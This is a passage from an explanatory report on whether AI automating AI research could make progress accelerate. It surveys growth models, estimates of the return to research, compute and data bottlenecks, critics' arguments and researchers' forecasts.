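- λ (lambda) measures how well research divides among more researchers. If λ is 0.6, doubling the researchers makes progress only 2^0.6, or 1.52, times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work.
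- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, then after A doubles, the same researchers raise it at only 0.71 times the previous percentage rate.

With a fixed number of researchers and β above zero, growth falls below exponential. Jones attributed the steady growth of real economies to population growth, which kept increasing the number of researchers.

AI could supply the extra researchers. Suppose AI does all the research, and a company spends a fixed amount of compute, C, on running it. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers:

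L = C × A

Putting this into the Jones equation gives:

dA/dt = c(CA)^λ A^(1 − β) = cC^λ A^(1 + λ − β)

Since C is fixed, this has the same form as dA/dt = kA^p, with:

p = 1 + λ − β

A higher A now speeds up research by adding researchers, and slows it down by using up ideas. Growth accelerates when the first effect is stronger, which means when λ is greater than β. Researchers usually express this as a ratio, the return to research:

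r = λ/β

Growth accelerates when r is above 1. Roughly speaking, r is the number of times efficiency doubles when research effort doubles once.

Ord writes r for the exponent, called p here, so readers can confuse it with the return to research. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, the exponent is 1.1 and the return to research is 1.2. Both pass 1 at the same point, so someone who mixes them up will be right about whether growth accelerates but wrong about how fast.

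With those values, each doubling takes 2^(−0.1), or about 0.93, times as long as the last. If the first takes 6 months, the tenth takes 3.2 months and all ten take about 45, compared with 60 at a constant rate. If ideas get harder to find more quickly, so that β is 0.75 and r is 0.8, each doubling takes 1.11 times as long as the last. Starting again from 6 months, the tenth doubling takes about 15 months and all ten take about 100.

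The two cases are hard to tell apart early on. After two years, A has grown about 23-fold in the accelerating case and 11-fold in the slowing one, compared with 16-fold at a constant rate. Published estimates of how fast AI algorithms improve differ by more than these two cases do, so it could easily remain unclear which case applies even with a few years of data.

Setting L = C × A also simplifies AI progress, because a thousandfold gain in A gives a company a thousand times as many AI researchers but makes none of them more intelligent. Ord therefore calls the result an "efficiency explosion" instead of an intelligence explosion. He regards it as something of a lower bound, because AI researchers could also work on making their successors more intelligent, and would presumably pursue whichever mix of efficiency and intelligence gains worked best.

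### Estimates of the return to research

Researchers can estimate r from periods when people did all the research. If research labour and efficiency both grow at steady rates, the Jones equation implies that:

r = growth rate of efficiency / growth rate of research labour

For example, if the number of researchers doubles every 12 months and efficiency doubles every 10 months, r is 1.2. Using such a figure to predict what AI will do assumes that AI researchers will run into the same diminishing returns as human researchers.

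*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) tests this shortcut on Stockfish, a chess program with unusually detailed records. Between 2013 and 2024, the program's efficiency rose by 55% a year, and the number of tests its developers ran rose by 23% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of about 2.4, which would mean strong acceleration. But neither rate was steady, and efficiency jumped in 2020 when the developers added a small neural network. Fitting the full equation, with an allowance for random jumps, gives an r of about 0.83, which would mean that growth slows.

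The Stockfish estimate has a standard error of 0.15, so values slightly above 1 are still plausible. Its input was also the number of tests run on computers, not the number of programmers, so it may describe the return to experiments better than the return to thinking.

For the whole US economy from 1948 to 2014, estimates of r range from about 0.25 to 0.32. The number of researchers and productivity rose almost in step over this period (correlation 0.974). Erdil and colleagues calculate that, as a result, the 67 years of data are only as useful as about three years for separating λ from β. The data give only weak evidence that the number of researchers affected productivity at all. The team had much less data on computer vision and several other kinds of software, and the ranges for those were wide.

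Choosing what to count as an input causes problems in every field. If a field's computing power grew along with its staff, and the extra experiments produced some of the progress, an estimate that counts only staff will overstate r. Effort also tends to go to research that already looks promising, so a rise in staff may be a result of fast progress as well as a cause of it.

For AI itself, Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, give a median estimate for r of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They build on earlier work by Daniel Eth and Davidson, who argued that the return could be high enough for progress to accelerate once AI automates AI research. The estimate starts from a single measurement, in computer vision, and adjusts it five times:

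| Step | Reason | r afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | In computer vision, training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of researchers | 1.4 |
| Upwards | More efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Upwards | Fine-tuning, better prompts and similar methods add further gains | 4 |
| Downwards | Compute for experiments would stop growing | 3 |
| Downwards | Researchers would no longer get bigger machines, which allow new kinds of algorithm | 1.7 |
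| Downwards | Returns get worse as a field matures | 1.2 |

The first adjustment has the largest effect on the final r. Davidson and Houlden chose a multiplier of 2 as a compromise between 1.7, from small machine-learning experiments, and 2.5, from studies of human productivity. With every other step unchanged, a multiplier of 1.7 gives a final r of about 1.02, and 2.5 gives about 1.5. A multiplier of 1.5 would give 0.9. The median of 1.2 is therefore quite weak evidence that r is above 1, and the range gives only about a 60% chance that progress would accelerate.

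### How large a burst could be

Even if r is below 1, progress could be very fast for a while, because AI might take over research suddenly and in large numbers. Davidson and Houlden imagine a company that replaces each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast. The company's research labour rises 900-fold, but its progress speeds up by much less.

In Davidson and Houlden's basic equation, having 30 times as many researchers makes software progress only 2.8 times as fast, because they duplicate work and share a fixed supply of compute for experiments. Having researchers think 30 times as fast makes progress 5.5 times as fast, because it adds no duplication. Together, the two changes make progress about 15 times as fast. Estimates from surveys of AI researchers, converted to the same measure, were between 10 and 28. Davidson and Houlden settled on a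 lower median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems would already have found some of the easy improvements.

They then simulate what happens if compute never grows. Software can't improve forever, so r falls as software approaches its limit. They place this limit between 6 and 16 factors of ten above the efficiency of the first fully automated researchers. Four of those factors would bring AI to the learning efficiency of a person, since a human lifetime of learning takes perhaps 10^24 calculations and they assume that training the first automated researcher will take 10^28. They acknowledge that much of the rest is guesswork.

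The simulations give these chances of a burst:

| Amount of progress, at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years' worth | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years' worth | About 20% | About 10% |

Three years of progress is about the gap between GPT-2 and the first version of ChatGPT. These probabilities are for what would happen after full automation and don't cover when it will come. They also assume that nobody pauses the work to check that it is safe.

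The accelerating loop contributes less to these results than one might expect. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent progress to software and half to compute. Even if software progress only held steady at eight times its recent rate, it alone would produce four years' worth of total progress in one year.

With the median values, the loop lowers that total. Software doubles about every 11 days at first. After roughly seven doublings, the pace peaks at about 15% above its initial level, then begins to slow because r has fallen to about 1. The year ends with around three years' worth of progress. In the median case, nearly all of the burst comes from the sudden arrival of a huge AI workforce. The loop matters much more for the ten-year outcomes, which generally occur only if r stays high and the limit is far away.

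Davidson and Houlden call their model a "back-of-the-envelope calculation" and don't have much confidence in the exact numbers. The model extrapolates smooth trends, so it doesn't account for a radically new kind of AI or for current methods that stop working soon after AI takes over the research.

### The 15% threshold

Davidson and Houlden start from AI that has already replaced every researcher. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop is strong enough now, while people and AI still work together. Their condition uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage by which one thing rises when another rises by 1%. Progress accelerates if the product of three of them is greater than 1:

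return to research × response of research effort to AI capability × response of AI capability to efficiency > 1

The return to research is r. In the simple model, L = C × A, so a 1% rise in efficiency raises research effort by 1%. The other two elasticities therefore multiply to 1, and the condition becomes r > 1. Measurements of present-day AI can be used in the longer version.

*Return to research.* Cunningham and colleagues use an estimate that algorithmic efficiency triples every year. They assume that research effort also triples, because research staff and chip supply have each grown roughly two- to threefold a year, or slightly more. This gives an r of ln 3/ln 3, or 1.

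*Response of capability to efficiency.* They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, and treat a gain in efficiency as equivalent to the same gain in training compute. Across past models, each doubling of compute goes with a rise of about 4.5 points, or an elasticity of about 6.5.

*Response of research effort to capability.* There is almost no direct evidence for this elasticity, so they work out how large it would have to be:

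1/(1 × 6.5) = 0.15

Research effort would have to rise by about 15% for each point on the index to keep progress at the same rate. If efficiency doubles and the index rises by 4.5 points, an increase of 15% a point roughly doubles research effort. With an r of 1, that is just enough to make up for the greater difficulty of the next doubling of efficiency. If effort rises by more than 15% a point, progress speeds up.

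Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with what has happened since February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet alongside its first coding agent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. At the start of that period, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. If its uplift has since risen to roughly 4 times, as Anthropic's own staff reported in a survey, the average gain per point is:

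ln 4/16 = 0.087, or about 9%

At this rate, the product of the three elasticities is about 0.56. To reach the threshold over the same 16 points, uplift would have had to rise to almost 12 times.

The team calls this calibration very rough. The fourfold figure comes from a survey about a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, and is probably too high even as a measure of staff output. Research effort also includes experiments as well as labour, so a given uplift for staff raises total effort by less. The high estimate of staff output and the role of experiments would both put the true figure below 9%.

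The estimate of r could move the answer the other way. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithms improve, and the result depends heavily on which one they use:

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Implied r | Threshold per index point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times (pretraining at the largest scale) | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times (the estimate used) | 1 | 15% |
| 10 times (all stages of training) | 2.1 | 7% |

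If efficiency rises tenfold a year and research effort only triples, 9% is already above the threshold. But research effort may also have grown faster than assumed, which would mean a lower r and a higher threshold. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months. The calibration supports a reasonable best guess that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, but it doesn't rule out that it is.

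An average over 16 points also hides any change in the gain per point. If the first eight points raised productivity by 3% each and the last eight by 14% each, the average would still be about 9%, but the latest models would be close to the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think something like this is happening. They note that the move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did, and see the surge in OpenAI's use of coding agents as a sign that the agents have become much more valuable. A company could test the current figure by measuring the gain from a single release. Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research 15% more productive.

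### Thresholds that change

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* reaches a similar condition by another route. It defines a "reproduction number", much like the one epidemiologists use for the spread of a disease:

reproduction number = (share of gains that survive × gain in research productivity) / growth in difficulty

The share of gains that survive is the part of AI's potential help that makes it through testing and into the next system. If AI agents write twice as much useful code but reviewers can check only half of the extra, much of the gain is lost. A small improvement leads to larger ones in later rounds if the ratio of each round's improvement to the previous round's is above 1, and the effect dies away if the ratio is below 1.

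In this model, hiring more researchers or buying more chips speeds up progress but doesn't change the reproduction number, so fast progress is poor evidence that the loop is sustaining itself. Slow progress doesn't rule it out either, because a loop that has just passed the threshold may accelerate too slowly for anyone to notice.

Companies can also pass the threshold together even if none passes it alone. Suppose each of two companies has a reproduction number of 0.7 from its own improvements and gains another 0.4 from the other's, through published papers, shared tools and staff who change jobs. The number for the pair is 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1. Anthropic's staff survey can't measure this effect, so a calibration based on one company may miss part of the loop.

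The condition can also hold for a while and then fail. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a training process with two necessary stages, only one of which AI can improve. If each stage uses half the compute, then by Amdahl's law even a hundredfold gain in one makes the whole process only about twice as efficient. Progress may speed up sharply as AI improves one stage and then stall until it can help with the other, a pattern they call a "growth spurt".

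They also separate the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the rest of the economy. AI might become extremely good at tuning training code, where a computer can check each result, but improve much more slowly at running a business or treating patients. In that case, A could accelerate while most people noticed little change.

### Revenue that buys more compute

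All of these calculations hold compute fixed. In practice, better AI earns more money, and AI companies spend much of it on chips. More chips allow larger training runs and more experiments, which produce better AI. Compute is then part of the feedback loop rather than an outside input.

This can make acceleration possible even when the software loop is too weak to sustain it. In the equations of Cunningham and colleagues, the strengths of the two loops add together:

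strength of software loop + strength of economic loop > 1

Their calibration puts the software loop's strength at about 0.56, so the economic loop would have to supply another 0.44. Counting only the chips used for training, the economic loop's strength is 6.5 times the percentage by which one more index point raises revenue. An increase of about 7% per point would therefore be enough if compute grew in pace with revenue. Counting the chips used for experiments as well would lower the required increase.

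Nobody has measured this percentage properly. Cunningham and colleagues report that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year, but some of that growth would have come from new customers finding uses for existing models. Companies also pay for most of their compute with investors' money, so their budgets depend on investors' expectations as well as on revenue.

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to the whole economy. Its model has two feedback loops. In the first, progress in one research sector speeds up progress in others. Better AI software can help engineers design better chips, for instance, and better chips let companies run more AI. In the second, economic output pays for more research in every sector, which raises output further. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together outweigh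 the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

In one simulation, AI automates all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors, and the model reaches a singularity within six years. This suggests that modest automation elsewhere could make up for weak returns in software. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't overturn the result if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough. But the simulation assumes full automation of software research, and current agents are still some way from that. The economic loop is also slower than the software loop, because a company can copy a better program at once but has to wait for new chips and data centres.

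## What could slow self-improvement, and how forecasters weigh it

Progress could slow even while the number of AI systems doing research keeps growing. Research needs experiments, training runs and data, any of which could run short, and AI may remain unable to do some parts of the work. The simplest model of self-improvement leaves out these limits and assumes that research is only thinking, which speeds up as more AI systems do it.

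### Tasks that AI cannot do

If an AI system can't tell a promising idea from a hopeless one, a million copies of it may not help much. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models this problem by treating AI research as many different tasks. AI can improve in capability, meaning the share of the tasks it can do, or in efficiency, meaning how much work each chip does on those tasks.

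Gains in efficiency alone run into a limit, as in Amdahl's law, because the tasks that people still have to do hold back total output. With the value Tadepalli uses for how easily one task can substitute for another, a company whose AI can do half the tasks can produce at most about 6 times the research its staff would produce alone. If AI can do 90% of the tasks, the limit is about 370 times. Gains in capability alone are limited too, because the company has to spread a fixed number of chips over more and more tasks.

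Capability and efficiency each have their own return to research, and progress keeps accelerating only if both returns are above 1. Tadepalli estimates a return of 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Progress kept accelerating in 49% of the simulations. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of them, so it looks like the more likely obstacle.

The estimate for capability may be too high, however. It relies on METR's time horizon, which comes from testing an AI system on a set of software and research tasks. The horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the system completes half the time. If the last tasks in AI research differ from these in kind as well as length, as the weak judgement of current agents suggests, capability could still slow self-improvement. Tadepalli's model also leaves out the compute that companies use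 for experiments and training, so its 49% does not account for several of the best-known objections.

### Compute for experiments

Suppose a company has 10,000 chip-hours a week for experiments, and testing one idea takes 1,000. It can test ten ideas a week, whether its researchers think of ten or ten thousand. In this case thinking and compute are complements, because more of one helps little without more of the other. But suppose the researchers think harder and find a test that takes only 10 chip-hours. They can now test 1,000 ideas a week on the same chips, so thinking has become a substitute for compute.

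Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute, a company that wants to keep its costs down will raise its compute per employee by σ%. Compute and labour are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1. With equal weight on both, a standard formula is:

research effort = (½K^((σ − 1)/σ) + ½L^((σ − 1)/σ))^(σ/(σ − 1))

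Here K is compute for experiments and L is research labour. Suppose both start at 1, and AI multiplies labour by 1,000 while compute stays the same. If σ is 2.58, research effort rises about 330-fold. If σ is 0.5, it almost doubles, and no amount of extra labour can make it double.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how easily compute can substitute for staff (σ), using data on staffing, wages and compute at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over this period, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. Comparing compute with staff in this way gave a σ of 2.58, meaning the two are strong substitutes.

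But the companies' models also grew, so testing an idea on a model of nearly full size took more and more compute. Whitfill and Wu therefore made a second estimate, replacing compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it could run. The price of one such experiment had risen faster than wages. In this estimate, σ was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero and would make experiments and labour almost perfect complements.

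A software-driven intelligence explosion is possible under the first estimate but nearly ruled out under the second. When σ is below 1, growth can accelerate without limit only if ideas get easier to find as the field advances. Whitfill and Wu think this is fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an explosion.

The data are too weak to show which of the two estimates is right. There are only 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second estimate, this amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. The first estimate is based on better data, but if it were right, allowing for the size of the models should have made no difference.

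The best reply to the second estimate is that researchers can learn a lot from small experiments. The Muon optimiser, for example, was shown to work in the nanoGPT speedrun before companies used it on much larger models. If small tests reliably predicted the results of training runs 1,000 times larger, a company could run 1,000 times as many experiments. Whitfill and Wu point out that a fixed advantage like this raises the limit but doesn't remove it. To remove it, AI would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests.

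Better judgement about which experiments to run helps too, but only up to a point. If one in ten of a team's experiments finds something useful, a team with perfect judgement can be at most ten times as fast, because at best every experiment succeeds. Luuk (2026) derives a ceiling of this kind in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* and tests it in simulations. When each test took 100 times as long, even a searcher with perfect judgement needed 902 units of time, up from 9.4.

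Luuk's model assumes that a more intelligent researcher can't design a shorter test or learn more from the same one. Luuk accepts that this limit is weaker in digital work, which includes most AI research. A company can test a small change to its training code in minutes, but a full training run for a large model takes weeks or months.

### Gains that appear only at scale

Small experiments can also miss important inventions. Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms made language model training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked for the sources of this gain by removing or replacing inventions in a small model. The changes they tested accounted for less than a 10-fold gain, and they estimated from other studies that the remaining inventions added less than another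 10-fold gain.

Gundlach and colleagues explain much of the gap by the fact that some inventions help more in larger training runs. The most important was the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. To reach a fairly poor level of loss, the LSTM needed about 8 times as much compute as the Transformer. To reach a better level, it needed 29 times as much. Extending these trends to the compute that notable models used in 2023 gives:

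| Change | Gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to the Transformer | 352 times |
| A better balance between model size and training data | 3.7 times |
| Other changes | 2.6 times |
| All of them together | About 3,360 times |

The gains from the first two changes depend on the size of the training run, and they make up 88% of the total gain when measured logarithmically. For a small training run of 10^16 calculations, the total gain might be only about 20-fold.

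Algorithms can therefore seem to improve when nobody has invented anything. Suppose a company trains the same type of Transformer every year with more compute. Its efficiency rises by about 63% a year when measured against an LSTM, but doesn't rise at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer. If much of the past progress came about this way, progress would slow once compute stopped growing.

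The largest Transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, so most of the 352-fold gain is an extrapolation and the size of the effect is uncertain. In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) had fitted formulas to published results and found negligible changes in how quickly loss falls with scale. The newer evidence from Gundlach and colleagues is more direct because they trained the different designs themselves, but it comes from much smaller models.

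There is also good evidence of fast progress at a fixed scale. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the switch from LSTMs to Transformers can't explain this drop. The nanoGPT speedrun became more than 20 times faster in two years on the same type of chips, although some of the speedup came from faster code rather than better learning methods.

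Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives a very rough estimate that algorithms would have improved about half as fast if compute had stayed fixed. Cunningham and colleagues use an r of 1 in their calibration. Halving it would double the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, from about 15% to 31% per index point. The effect on Davidson and Houlden's estimate should be smaller, because they had already lowered r from 3 to 1.7 for a closely related reason.

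Forethought, which published Davidson and Houlden's estimate, also suggests that scale could make an explosion more likely. If bigger computers make new kinds of algorithm worth using, a company that automates its research with many more chips may find improvements that are out of reach today. Past progress would then be a poor guide to how many improvements remain.

### Progress that comes from better data

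Researchers often use "algorithmic progress" for the improvement that remains after they account for compute, so the term includes better data. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Millidge (2025) argues from experience that data account for a large fraction of this progress. For example, the Qwen3 models have almost the same design and training set-up as the older Llama 2 but perform far better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3's training data included a great deal of text written to teach mathematics, code and other skills that benchmarks measure.

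Millidge suggested testing the claim by training old and new model designs on old and new data. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han (2026) did this on a small scale in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*. They took one public training recipe and one public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models using the combinations, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Using the newest of both made it about 15 times as efficient. The gains seem to overlap, since multiplying them would give 44 times.

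Data quality may matter less in the largest models. Patel and Han point out that a small model has little capacity to spare for bad text, while a large one can probably cope with it. Many newer recipes were also designed to keep huge training runs from failing, a benefit that can't be seen in small experiments. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most software progress may come from better data, and notes that some estimates of its speed can change nearly tenfold under different assumptions. That is a serious problem for forecasts, because in Tadepalli's simulations progress kept accelerating in 85% of runs when efficiency growth was in the fastest fifth of the assumed range, and in none when it was in the slowest fifth.

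If data have driven much of the progress, the loop could slow when good data run out. Most of the datasets Patel and Han used are selections from the same collection of web pages, and filtering a fixed collection can improve it only so much. Companies can pay experts to demonstrate their work, but those demonstrations won't teach a model skills that no person has.

Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) considers what happens beyond that point. AI would have to create data better than anything people have produced, for example by thinking about a problem for a long time and training on the result. It would also have no human writing to learn from about methods that AI had just invented, whereas current models know the Transformer from millions of blog posts, tutorials and programs.

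Forethought expects these problems to slow progress without stopping it from accelerating. Suppose three improvements would have taken 12, 6 and 3 months. If the lack of human data makes each one take 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, but each still takes half as long as the one before. Forethought would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of the explosion.

This argument depends on the handicap staying about the same. If the three improvements took 1.5, 3 and 6 times as long as they otherwise would have, each would take 18 months and the acceleration would disappear. Forethought gives reasons to expect a constant handicap, but nobody has trained AI far enough beyond human skill in research to measure it. Patel and Han report a more practical reply from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt. He argues that many past improvements in data came from trying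 different datasets and seeing which produced the best model, and that automated researchers should be good at this.

### Skills that don't spread

AI has improved fastest at work that a computer can check, and these gains may not carry over to other work. Companies already spend heavily on teaching models one kind of task at a time. According to Millidge, they pay doctors and other experts to write out their reasoning, and they build copies of websites such as Amazon and Airbnb for agents to practise on. If every skill has to be taught this way, improving AI will stay slow and expensive.

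Some measures of progress could make this problem hard to see. Suppose a system fails at one task in 100, then one in 1,000, and then none. The average number of tasks between failures rises from 100 to 1,000 to infinity, while the success rate rises from 99% to 99.9% to 100%. Ord uses a similar example to show that a curve can climb to infinity when a system has merely mastered one kind of task. He notes that METR's time horizon behaves somewhat like this.

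Forethought replies that learning methods transfer much better than trained models do. A network trained on chess plays Go badly, but the method that trained it works for both games, as AlphaZero showed. Evolution shaped the human brain for tasks such as hunting, but people also use it to learn physics. So if AI researchers invented a method that learns from as few examples as a person needs, companies could apply it to almost any job. A thousand people recording their work for four months would provide more than 300 years of experience, though many employers might refuse to share the recordings.

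The reply is strongest for the period after AI has become very good at AI research. Before then, companies still have to teach AI the parts of research that are hard to check. Forethought accepts that there are few examples of good research taste to learn from, and that this could delay the automation of AI research. Narrowness is therefore a better reason to expect the explosion to start late than to expect it to be slow once it starts.

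### The time each loop takes

In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, every improvement starts to help at once. In practice, a company has to design, train and test a new model before the model can help to build the next one. Ord calls the time for one turn of the loop the generation time, and proves that capability reaches infinity in finite time only if two conditions hold:

- The generation times add up to a finite total.
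- Capability grows without limit as the number of turns increases.

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop that meets both conditions in 1985. Suppose AI systems do all the research needed to double the speed of computers, and the first doubling takes two years. The AI systems now run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and so on:

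2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

If the first doubling takes 2 years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 4 years. But the total time can grow without limit even if each doubling is shorter than the last. If they take 2 years, then 2/2, 2/3, 2/4 and so on, the time per doubling still shrinks towards zero, but 100 doublings take about 10 years and a million take about 29.

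The theorem also means that bigger improvements can't make up for slow loops. If every loop takes at least a day, at most 365 fit in a year, and a finite number of finite improvements can't add up to infinity. But if the loops get shorter quickly enough, even the same small improvement each time can add up to infinity within a finite time.

Growth can still be extremely fast without reaching infinity. Suppose each loop takes a month and adds the square of the current capability:

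new A = A + A²

A starts at 1 and rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442 over five months. In the continuous version, dA/dt = A², A would reach infinity after one month. The delay between improvements keeps A finite, but growth is still far faster than exponential.

Ord thinks there is probably a minimum time that each generation of improvement must take. An agent can rewrite its harness in seconds, but better pretraining takes months, and a new generation of chip-making machines can take decades. The quickest loops would probably run out of improvements if everything else stayed the same. Ord therefore thinks growth could plausibly speed up as machines replaced people in the loop, settle at a fast exponential rate, and then level off.

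This objection is strong against literally infinite growth but weak against rapid change. If AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace. It would also be hard to tell what kind of growth was under way. Monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% might look like the start of a singularity, but growth that kept rising by ten percentage points a month would never reach one.

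### General critics and replies

Some critics doubt the idea of an intelligence explosion. In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that a better brain alone would not produce one, because intelligence depends on its surroundings. A human brain, he wrote, achieves little without a body, a culture and tools. He also argued that science already improves itself, since discoveries lead to better tools and more scientists, yet its progress has been roughly steady because each new discovery takes more effort than the last.

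Yudkowsky replied that people built the culture and tools that Chollet had in mind, while chimpanzees in the same world did not. A fairly modest difference in brains can therefore have enormous effects. The example of science is also less relevant because human brains have stayed much the same throughout its history, whereas an AI that improves AI would change the researcher as well as the tools. This answers the claim that an explosion is impossible in principle, but Chollet's point about rising effort still has to be settled by measurement.

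The philosopher David Thorstad, in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, also argues that ideas get harder to find and that some input will run short. He points out that huge increases in computing power have often brought only steady gains in performance, as in chess. Ord's discussion of measurement contains a good reply. Chess ratings use a logarithmic scale, on which a lead of 400 points means odds of about 10 to 1. If a program gains 400 points every few years, its rating climbs in a straight line, but its odds against its original version multiply by ten each time. The same progress can look linear or exponential, and neither measure shows how much better the program would be at research.

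The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008, thought that progress comes from many small improvements made by many different groups, so a single AI project would be unlikely to get far ahead of everyone else. Yudkowsky expected a few deep insights to matter more. Gundlach and colleagues found that a single design change, the Transformer, produced most of the gain in training efficiency, which supports Yudkowsky's view in that area. But the Transformer soon spread to every company, which is closer to what Hanson expected. Hanson's argument is also compatible with a very rapid acceleration shared by the whole economy.

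Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that new technology changes the world slowly because organisations take years to rearrange their work around it. This is a good reason to expect a delay between better AI and its effects on hospitals, for example. The argument applies less to AI companies, where staff started using coding agents for most of their programming within about a year. If self-improvement happens mainly within those companies, slow adoption elsewhere would limit it only by reducing the money available for chips.

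### What researchers and forecasters expect

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 AI researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, and only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But 16 gave technical reasons to doubt explosive growth. Compute came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in 5.

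Researchers at the leading companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. The company researchers had seen earlier objections fail firsthand. But people who believe in fast progress are also more likely to join these companies, and the companies need to impress investors. Academics face the opposite pressure, and one said that raising the subject could get a person "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". The interviews covered a small, non-random sample and took place before most of the progress of 2026.

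Published forecasts are hard to compare because they concern different events. In Import AI, Jack Clark puts the chance that a frontier model will be able to train its own successor without human help at about 60% by the end of 2028 and 30% by the end of 2027. Clark assumes that AI research is mostly engineering, which AI is learning quickly, and that the rest takes only a little creativity. The 2027 figure is lower because Clark is unsure whether AI will have that creativity by then. If no model can train its own successor by the end of 2028, Clark would conclude that the current approach has a basic flaw that people will have to fix.

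The AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, expects faster progress. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) reports a unanimous view that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. It puts the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 at between 35% and 65%. The forecast is based mainly on an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company, and such estimates have often been too high.

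The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his mind in the same month. Earlier in 2026, he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, he expects AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason for the change, so his forecast assumes that AI research will follow a similar path.

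The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In a debate on Patel's podcast in late November, he gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation was 2040. He has previously argued that better algorithms depend on a growing supply of compute for experiments, and that AI still lacks several abilities that most jobs require.

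### The judgements behind the forecasts

Some of the apparent disagreement arises because the forecasters are predicting different events. Clark's 60% and Erdil's 20% have the same deadline, but Clark is forecasting automated AI research and Erdil an explosion. Both could be right if one in three cases of automated research led quickly to AI better than any expert. Erdil and the AI Futures Project disagree more clearly, because their forecasts describe similar levels of ability. The AI Futures Project gives the higher probability even though its deadline is a year earlier.

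Much of that gap depends on whether extra thinking can make up for a fixed supply of compute. Whitfill and Wu's first estimate suggests that automated research would speed up progress a great deal, while their second suggests a short burst followed by a wait for more chips. An AI company could help settle this by giving some research teams far more agents but no more compute for experiments, and comparing their progress with that of other teams.

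Forecasters also disagree about what AI's success in mathematics implies for AI research. An AI system can use a proof checker to find out within minutes whether a proof is right, while an open question in AI research may take weeks of experiments, and the results may still be disputed. Patel's forecast depends on the skills carrying over despite this difference. Clark's depends on it less, because he thinks AI can make progress even if it remains fairly uncreative. Among the academics Field and colleagues interviewed, those who expected major obstacles tended to see new ideas as the hard part, so better engineering skills in AI systems would not change their minds.

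## How faults and goals pass from one AI generation to the next

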